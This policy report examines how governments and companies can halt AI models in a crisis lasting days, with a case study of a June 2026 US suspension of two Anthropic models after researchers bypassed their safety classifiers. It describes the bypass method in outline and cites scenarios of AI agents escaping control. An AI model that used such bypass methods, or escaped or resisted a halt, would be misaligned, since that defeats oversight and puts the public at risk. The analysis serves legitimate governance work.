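# Designing AI shutdown and pause authorities that work in a crisis lasting days

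## What halting an AI model involves and why a crisis of days makes it hard

A halt is an ordered stop to the training of a new AI model or the use of an existing one. It can last a few days or be permanent. A halt authority is the legal or corporate power to order a halt, together with the procedure for using it. Governments or a company's own officers can hold this power. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which a small number of companies build. A frontier model has no single off switch because it exists in several places and forms at once.

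### How developers make, store and run a model

A developer makes a model in a training run, which takes weeks or months of computation on many thousands of specialised chips. During the run, the chips adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. A stopped run can resume from the latest checkpoint, so an interruption loses the work done since that save and the time the chips sit idle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from "post-training", which follows the initial run and includes refining a model for particular tasks. An order that stops only the initial run therefore leaves the developer free to improve the latest checkpoint through post-training.

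The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Running it to produce answers or actions is called inference, and much of this happens in data centres that belong to companies other than the developer. Claude Fable 5 was one of the two Anthropic models in the US suspension of June 2026. When it launched, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered customers two separate routes to it, and Asianet Newsable reported that Microsoft added it to its own cloud service at the same time. By September AWS (2026) was also offering the next version, Fable 5.1, on its cloud for US government customers. Product names don't reliably show which model is running. The other suspended model, Claude Mythos 5, was the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests), so an order that named only Fable would have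 left the same underlying model running under another name.

A halt may also interrupt a task in progress. According to AWS's technical documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, the model can work on its own on tasks that last several days and can hand parts of them to sub-agents. Stopping it partway could leave a customer with a half-moved database and no record of which data had been moved.

Developers use new models inside the company before releasing them. This internal use is mostly invisible from outside, and withdrawing a product from sale does not stop it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's own tests suggest that a new model is dangerous, but the company uses it for AI research anyway because it fears that a less cautious competitor would do so first. Access can then widen quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases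 Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-level model and released a public version less than three months later.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can then download. An order to the developer cannot halt the downloaded copies. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the best proprietary ones by only several months.

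"Turn it off" could therefore mean any of these:

| Order | What stops | What can continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop the training run | Work on the new model | Use and refinement of saved checkpoints |
| Withdraw the model from customers | Outside use through the developer and its cloud partners | Internal deployment |
| Stop all inference | Every use that the developer and its partners control | Stolen or downloaded copies |
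| Lock away or delete the weights | A quick restart, and further copying from that store | Copies held elsewhere |
| Take down an open-weight model | New downloads from the official source | Every copy that people already have |

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts emergency measures, some much more drastic than halting a model, into three classes by severity. The mildest class disrupts at most one data centre. The middle class includes shutting down whole cloud regions and cutting networks. The most severe extends to power grids and could itself cause a catastrophic loss of life. Halting a model or a training run belongs to the lower two classes, and one reason to be able to do it promptly is that a government might then not have to consider the third.

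### Seconds, days and months

Some failures happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 comparison of nuclear and cyber command, Feaver and Geers point out that a cyberattack has often done its damage before commanders can collect evidence, and conclude that some automatic response is inevitable. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about AI systems that interact faster than people can supervise them, and recommends circuit breakers. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops activity for a fixed time when a set threshold is crossed. Stock exchanges use them, and nuclear reactors have a comparable automatic shutdown. Circuit breakers are better suited to accidents, which end once the link between the systems is broken, than to an adversary, which can adapt and wait for the reset.

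Ordinary regulation can address a hazard over months if the hazard stays roughly the same while an agency studies it. The agency can gather evidence, publish a draft rule, hear objections and defend the result in court. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AI often changes faster than the traditional policy cycle.

A crisis lasting days gives people time to decide, and the stakes are too high to leave everything to an automatic rule, but nobody yet knows what is going on. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times. The players, including current and former US officials, acted as the president's senior national security advisers. In the first round, a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody can say who launched it. In the second, set a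 week later, the attacker turns out to be a population of uncontrolled AI agents, which have by then spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

In the first round, the players' options were mutually exclusive. They wanted to mobilise against China if it had attacked, but they needed its help quickly to lock down networks if an AI system had got loose. So they looked for steps worth taking regardless of who or what was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres. This supports having a halt authority, because a halt is one of the few strong measures that don't require knowing who or what is responsible. However, the players doubted that the government could carry out a targeted shutdown.

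Evidence in these crises is partial, however diligent the investigators, because different organizations see different parts of the incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, note that a developer may see the dangerous event, such as someone copying the weights out of its systems, but not the harm that follows elsewhere. A hospital or a police force may see the harm without knowing that a model was involved. This makes it harder to choose a trigger, the event or measurement that starts a halt or forces a decision about one. A trigger that requires confirmed harm may be met only after a halt is no longer useful. If a warning arrives on the Friday evening of a holiday weekend, three days can also pass before the relevant offices reopen.

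Researchers on emergency preparedness expect crises lasting days largely because AI incidents can develop faster than governments make policy. Smith and colleagues think that US policy on very advanced AI will probably evolve more through crises and specific incidents than through rules made beforehand. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the problem. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which a system has escaped its developer's control but still depends on hardware that people can identify and switch off. CNAS called an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated testing environment. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026),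 in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, list 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis. They rated 13 of these and judged that 12 would generally require advance preparation. They consider this result tentative because they rated so few capabilities, each at most twice.

None of this work measures how long AI crises last, and RAND chose the one-week gap for its scenario. The evidence is still enough to plan on. It suggests that the time available for a useful halt may well be shorter than any normal rule-making process, and that a government that has prepared nothing will probably spend most of that time working out who is in charge.

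### When the deciding bodies are themselves impaired

Scholars of crisis management have a settled definition of a crisis, which Boin and 't Hart (2007) give in *The Crisis Approach* as a combination of serious threat, time pressure and high uncertainty. Kuipers and Wolbers (2021), in *Organizational and Institutional Crisis Management*, use the narrower term "institutional crisis" for one that affects an organisation itself and puts its capacity and legitimacy in question. Their best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public power company. After the nuclear regulator forced it to close five reactors in 1985, two chairmen stepped down and the organisation laid off almost half its staff.

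For a halt authority, it is more useful to define an institutional crisis narrowly, as one in which the bodies that are supposed to decide on a halt are themselves impaired. The usual causes are a vacancy, a leadership dispute, a cyberattack and a funding lapse. With a vacancy, nobody may have the legal power to sign the order. In a leadership dispute, two people may each claim the office, leaving engineers unable to tell whose order is valid. After a cyberattack, the right official may be available but unable to reach the others or see the data. Kuipers and Wolbers observe that an IT breakdown can cut off services, internal communications and access to vital information all at once. A funding lapse may leave the official in place but send home the analysts who would have explained the evidence to her.

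The AI incident may cause these impairments, or they may be unrelated to it. In RAND's exercise, the attack also threatened the systems for responding to it, so many players wanted secure communications and backups.

Continuity planners, who work out how an organisation keeps going when it loses people or buildings, have a different remedy for each kind of loss. An order of succession ranks the people who take over an office when its holder cannot act. A delegation of authority, written in advance, lets a named official use another's power under stated conditions. Devolution transfers essential duties to staff at another site when headquarters cannot perform them. All three make it more likely that somebody can order a halt, but they also increase the number of people who could order one wrongly.

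### A missed halt and a wrongful halt

A halt authority can fail because a needed halt comes too late or not at all. It can also fail because someone orders a halt wrongly, either because the evidence misled them or because they had no right to give the order. Even a quick and competent response can be wrong. Boin and 't Hart recall the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators misread a warning, applied the correct procedure for a problem they did not have, and made the real problem worse.

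The classic statement of this trade-off comes from nuclear command, where the political scientist Peter Feaver named it the "always/never" dilemma, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recounts. Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and never go off by accident or on anyone else's order. These two demands conflict, as Feaver and Geers explain. In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorised commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to obtain a decision from him, and up to seven senior commanders held such powers at various times until the 1970s. This dealt with the danger that the president might be dead or out of contact. But a commander who can act when cut off from Washington must already hold everything needed to issue a valid order. That commander could therefore also issue an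 unauthorised order, and subordinates could not tell it from a valid one.

Setting a quorum, the number of authorised people who must agree before a halt order is valid, means balancing the risk that a needed halt fails against the risk that an unneeded one goes ahead. Suppose three officials share the power. Each has a one-in-ten chance of being unreachable when a halt is needed, and a one-in-ten chance of favouring a halt when none is needed. If any one of them can act alone, a needed halt fails 0.1% of the time and an unneeded one goes ahead 27% of the time. Requiring all three to agree swaps the two figures, and requiring two of the three makes each error 2.8% likely. These figures hold only if the officials' failures are independent. In a real crisis they often would not be, since one cyberattack could cut off all three officials and one faulty test result could mislead them all.

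Feaver and Geers add the demand that civilians keep firm control of the weapons, which makes the dilemma a trilemma. Halt authorities face a similar problem. The power to stop a company's main product is valuable for reasons unrelated to safety, and a design that makes halts fast and reliable can still put that power in the wrong hands.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weakest on reversibility. Nobody can take back a nuclear strike, whereas a training run can resume from its checkpoint and a suspended model can return to service. Failing to halt a model may be irreversible, because once its weights have spread it may no longer be possible to shut it down. Feaver and Geers found the case for advance authorisation much stronger for defensive weapons, which must be used quickly to be effective and may do less harm if someone uses them without permission. A halt resembles those more than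 it resembles a missile launch, so its designers can reasonably lean further than nuclear planners could towards ensuring that it always works when needed.

The rules for halting a model cannot always favor a halt, because wrongful halts also harm customers in the middle of a task and services that depend on the model. Two provisions limit that harm. An expiry date ends the halt on a set day unless someone renews it, and restart conditions state what must be shown before the model may run again. But if an institutional crisis leaves the body responsible for renewal unable to act, a justified halt will expire and the model will come back on.

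## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone that night, and Fable did not come back for more than 18 days. The US government had never before explicitly limited the release of a frontier model, as Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026).

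Most of the people who described the episode to reporters did so anonymously, and they disagree about who refused what, but the order of events is much better established. Anthropic published two accounts, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) on the night of the suspension and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) at the end of the month. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* draws on sources from both sides, while Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, rely mainly on administration officials. Willison (2026), a user, documented the moment of the cut-off in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* by publishing the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until the model stopped responding.

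| Date and time (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners | Anthropic |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon warns officials that its researchers have bypassed the models' safeguards | Axios |
| 12 June, morning | Senior officials meet to discuss a response | Cai and Haslett |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By the company's account, officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios |
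| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter | Anthropic |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering | Willison |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | Anthropic |

### From Amazon's warning to the order

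Anthropic had been cautious with this family of models. In April it gave the first version to only a few organisations, which could use its hacking skills to find and repair flaws in their own software, and it tested Fable 5's safety classifiers with the US government before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios' source said only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. An agency that does not object may have found nothing wrong or may not have finished looking.

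Relations between Anthropic and the US government were already bad. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that Anthropic then told officials it had extended Mythos access to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 they had approved. One of these was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* identifies the company, citing Wired. SK Telecom denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off access promptly when officials asked.

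According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened export controls over that episode a couple of weeks before it imposed them. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, was pushing for emergency controls before Fable came out. So the government had probably done some of the groundwork before Amazon called, and one starting from nothing could well need more than a day.

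Accounts of the warning differ. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call about something else, and that White House officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was answering a government request for feedback. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials. Amazon had also told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models, so it is hard to see a purely commercial motive for the warning.

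On Friday morning officials tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They told Cai and Haslett that the company said he was unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon, that he was on the phone within 75 minutes, and that Anthropic offered other senior leaders in the meantime. If that is right, the 90-minute clock may have started before he had spoken to anyone in government. He then joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., and the letter arrived almost three hours later.

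### Why an order about foreign nationals became a shutdown for everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a letter lets the department tell one company, in confidence and without public rule-making, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Lutnick cited a regulation on exports that might serve foreign military intelligence and a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the interim-control power before.

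The letter covered every destination and every "foreign person", wherever located. Under the deemed export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The letter therefore applied to a French engineer in Ohio and to Anthropic's own foreign staff, but not to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have helped, because the rule depended on users' nationality rather than their location. Many requests also do not come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so a foreign employee may be using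 a restricted model without logging in to it. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches, so Anthropic would have risked a violation with every request if it had tried to serve only Americans.

The result was close to what officials had wanted. By Anthropic's account, they had asked it that afternoon to take both models down. The letter did not order that, but it made any other course impractical. This is an awkward way to get a shutdown, because the scope of the halt depends on how good the company's identity checks are. A developer that verified passports could have kept serving its American customers, and the supposed danger from them would have been the same.

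Customers had no warning of the shutdown. Developers found that automated work had stopped partway through, and companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). Anthropic left its other models running and, in an error message recorded in Willison's log, told users to switch to the older Opus 4.8. The shutdown also strengthened calls abroad for countries to control their own AI. British MP Al Carns said that UK hospitals had been using Fable, as Nolan reports in *How a warning from Amazon* (2026), and former French prime minister Édouard Philippe argued that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

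A few early users kept access throughout to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos still accessible to early users despite US shutdown order*, which relays a Bloomberg report, names Cisco and the security company Dragos among those that confirmed they still had access. The wording that the Harvard Law Review quotes from Lutnick's letter covers "Claude Mythos 5" and "Claude Fable 5", and Anthropic announced the same night that its other models would stay available. The most likely explanation is therefore that the order did not cover Mythos Preview, and there is no good evidence that Anthropic breached it. Nobody has said publicly whether officials left that model out on purpose.

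### The dispute over the refusal and the evidence

The administration says Anthropic refused a reasonable request. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls when he refused. Senior officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

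A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". Officials may also have had another motive. A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti (*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026) that officials suspected that a China-linked group had obtained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this work belonged to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (S&P Global, 2026).

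Anthropic argues that the danger was small and that officials never showed otherwise. In its statement that night, it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of behaviours rather than a specific one. The company had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It argued that recalling a model for this would set a standard that stopped every developer's new releases.

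The company also disputes that it refused. A source close to it told Axios that it had not declined to resolve the issue, and another said that a "national security threat" was cited on the 1 p.m. call without further details. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts, but that this order did not meet that standard.

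The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, officials asked for action, Amodei argued that the bypass was minor, and Fable was still running when the letter arrived. An official who thought the danger was urgent would see an hour of argument as a refusal. The substantive disagreement is about how much Amazon's finding mattered.

On that point, the public evidence favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from Anthropic. In Anthropic's later tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's report described Fable finding. Anthropic also disclosed in this second account, but not in its first, that Fable had in one case written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

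Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read the paper at Anthropic's request and thought the order was misguided. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes what the researchers did. They asked the models to review open-source code with known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws, for security issues, but Fable refused. They then asked for fixes and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work and argues that no developer can remove the ability without making a model worse at defence.

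More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "are not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper, so their signatures are decent evidence about what rival models can do but weak evidence about what Amazon found.

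The comparison with weaker models also doesn't fully answer the officials' worry. One told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. On this view, the capability behind Fable's filters is what matters. If outsiders can get past the filters for a harmless request within three days of launch, perhaps somebody will soon do so for a harmful one. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak. But it replies that it deliberately set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within that margin. Outsiders can't settle the point because the government has published neither the NSA's assessment nor its own.

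### Doubts about the legal basis

Lawyers mostly doubted that the Commerce Department had the power it used. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. It also notes that a bill then before Congress would have granted authority over such access, which suggests that the authority did not yet exist. The firm found no precedent for turning a rule about military intelligence in particular countries into a worldwide licence requirement.

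The Harvard Law Review essay argues that it is hard to say Anthropic has released the technology, because a customer who sends a prompt gets an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. The department's best reply would be that someone could distill the model by asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. But under the department's own rules, merely potential access to a technology isn't a release of it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

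Law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued more broadly that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who thinks such restrictions may sometimes be justified, likewise called for a statutory process with clear rules.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn it and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A halt lasting under three weeks can easily end before a judge decides whether it was lawful. Without a ruling, another official could use the same kind of letter, and another company could defy it in the hope that it is invalid.

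### How the models came back

Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces the wording from Bloomberg. The letter set out how to apply for licences but not what would end the controls. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan were told that the talks had ended in an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. If those accounts are right, Anthropic could not have met the first restart condition.

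The government first relaxed the restrictions on 26 June, and only for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports, citing the letter, that Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Restoring the less protected model first makes sense if the concern is who has access, since the government could vet a short list of users but not the public.

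Fable took longer partly because more people had to agree. On 27 June Axios reported that other agencies considered it safe but the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve. Imposing the controls had been simpler because one department could do it quickly without the others' approval. Kessler testified that the June letter went through no interagency review, and that letters of this type do not need the formal sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give on licence applications.

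Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also announced that it would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

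The technical fix was a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding, roughly as Moussouris had predicted. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testing body thought well of the safeguards in place when the order went out. Anthropic has not said how long the classifier took to train, but it is very unlikely that anyone could have built and tested it in 90 minutes, so the 12 June demand to fix or withdraw the model left withdrawal as the only practical option.

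The order also affected companies that had not received one. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his bureau had tools against those who stayed outside the voluntary review process.

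### How far the case applies to a harder crisis

The government went from a warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, including the four hours and 38 minutes Anthropic took to carry out the order. The technical work may have needed much less time, because Amodei and his colleagues were still arguing with officials after they learned that controls were coming. The figure is best read as an upper limit on the time a cooperative developer needs to withdraw a model from customers.

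There was also time to gather better evidence. Anthropic said on the night of 12 June that it had already checked the reported abilities against other models. A neutral laboratory given the same report could probably have made that comparison before the letter went out, or at least within the first days of the halt.

In other respects this was an easy case. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but complied. It had just filed to sell shares to the public and faced criminal penalties for defying the order, so it had strong reasons to comply. The relevant officials were in office, and the longest delay in reaching anyone was about an hour. The fear throughout was that people would misuse the models. The models were not acting on their own, and nobody suspected them of copying themselves or resisting the shutdown.

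The order was also narrower than its effects suggest. It did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using either model inside the company or require anyone to lock away the weights. No training run stopped, so the case offers no evidence on how quickly a developer could interrupt one or whether the developer would keep refining the last checkpoint.

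## Which governments can order a halt, under laws in force and proposed

The Commerce Department relied on export rules in June 2026 because the United States has no law written for halting an AI model. The European Union has one, and China can suspend AI services offered to its public. But none of these powers clearly lets a government stop a training run or a developer's internal use of its own model. Several bills in the US Congress would go further, though none had passed by early December 2026.

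The table compares the main powers in force with the AI Kill Switch Act, a proposal whose text settles most of these points.

| Power | Who orders, on what finding | Against whom | How fast | How long | Appeal | Training runs and internal use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department: an export may serve a prohibited use | The company that gets the letter | At once | Until withdrawn | No quick route | Only where foreigners have access |
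| Defense Production Act | President or a delegated agency: national defence requires it | US companies | Untried for a halt | Not fixed | Courts | In theory |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President: a declared emergency with a largely foreign source | Parties to dealings with foreigners | After the declaration | One year, renewable | Courts | Not a purely domestic run |
| Communications Act, section 606(c) | President: war or national emergency | Owners of certain electronic devices | After the proclamation | One year, renewable | Courts | Possibly, by closing a data centre |
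| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission: the step is necessary and appropriate | Providers of general-purpose models | No fixed time | Not fixed | EU courts | Mostly not |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland Security Secretary: a listed incident has occurred | Large companies that offer their models to others | "As soon as practicable" | No expiry date | Petition within 48 hours, court within 60 days | Not mentioned |

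### What existing US law can stop

*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the research group LawAI, surveys the federal laws that might help control advanced AI and concludes that they could not support a full system of tracking and licensing. A halt requires less legal authority, since one valid order against one company may be enough.

Export controls are the quickest of these laws to use. In August 2022 the Commerce Department sent the chipmaker Nvidia an "is informed" letter, the type Anthropic later received, and Nvidia immediately needed a licence to export certain chips to China and Russia. But the rules generally don't apply to software that its maker has already published without restrictions, so the department can't use them to recall an open-weight model.

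An order forbidding a developer to publish its weights would raise First Amendment objections. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software because they restrained speech in advance. LawAI's memorandum suggests that the government would have a better case for restricting weights, because they instruct a computer but people can't read them.

The more serious limit is that export controls apply only when there is an export, or at least some link to a prohibited use. One rule restricts Americans' conduct directly, requiring a licence for almost any work that they know may assist certain foreign weapons programmes or military intelligence services. But if a model started acting on its own in an American data centre, there might be no foreign user or foreign military involved. The department could bar the developer's foreign staff from the model, which might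 badly slow a training run if they were essential to it, but the American engineers could continue.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, gives the president wide powers over industry for "national defense", a term Congress has repeatedly broadened. The government can make companies prioritize certain contracts, and it can allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI's memorandum describes how the government might use these powers against an AI developer. It could order a company that failed to meet safety requirements to give other work priority over its frontier model, or allocate scarce chips only to companies that met them. In principle, this could stop a training run.

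Ordering a halt under the Defense Production Act would also be a very aggressive use of the law. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the Act to get masks and ventilators made, which is much closer to its usual purpose. When the Biden administration used it to make AI developers report on their models, critics objected that the Act concerns production, not restriction. The memorandum calls that objection legally dubious, but it would be stronger against a halt, because a duty to report is much less restrictive than an order to stop.

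Recent uses have followed the older pattern. The Act featured in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models (Grantham-Philips, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*, February 2026). In June 2026, President Trump invoked it to replenish weapon stocks run down by the war with Iran (The National, *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies*, 2026). The 2019 renewal was due to expire in September 2025, so the Act evidently remained in force after that date, but anyone planning to rely on it for a halt would need to check when it next expires.

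The Act's provisions on voluntary agreements are less dramatic but may be more useful. They let the president approve agreements between companies and protect those who follow them from antitrust suits. LawAI's memorandum mentions agreements to pause training runs or limit their growth. Developers could negotiate one before a crisis and activate it within hours, but it would not bind a company that refused to sign.

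The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving a foreign country or national after declaring an emergency. By the memorandum's count, it was the only or main basis for 65 of the 71 national emergencies declared since 1976, so officials know how to use it. The president could use it to stop a developer selling access abroad, or to stop foreigners renting American computing power to train a model. But the emergency must originate wholly or substantially outside the country, so the Act would be a natural choice against a foreign group running a stolen model and a poor one for a domestic accident. It also exempts "informational materials", which might or might not include model weights.

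Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is the only one of these powers that directly targets hardware. In a war or national emergency, it lets the president shut down devices that emit radio waves in a broad range of frequencies and could serve as navigational aids beyond five miles. That definition could arguably cover the computers in a data centre. But no president has ever used the power, and according to the memorandum, courts are unlikely to accept this reading. A data-centre operator would therefore have reasonable legal grounds to hesitate over such an order, and in a crisis lasting days, the delay could matter as much as the eventual ruling.

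The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has come closer than any of these to permanently removing a model. In several settlements, it made companies delete models they had built with illegally collected data. Those settlements required investigation and negotiation, which take too long for an emergency.

### The European and Chinese powers

The EU AI Act contains the most explicit halt power now in force in a Western jurisdiction. Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls this a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing these rules. An amendment that took effect in late July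 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The EU AI Act's procedure for withdrawing a model looks better suited to a dispute lasting months than to a crisis lasting days. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and its AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measures. Article 93 doesn't require either step before a withdrawal, so the Commission could probably move faster. The harder problem is that the power applies to the EU market and doesn't cover most purely internal use. A Californian developer could withdraw its model from Europe and continue training and running it in the United States.

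China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. They don't apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. China's national emergency response plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among its risks. Such a plan can set out officials' responsibilities, which is valuable in the first hours, but it doesn't give them a new legal power over a developer's internal models.

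### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The bill would require large AI companies to keep a working way to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it.

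The bill covers a system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system, offers it to third parties and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A developer that trained a very capable model but sold nothing would therefore be exempt.

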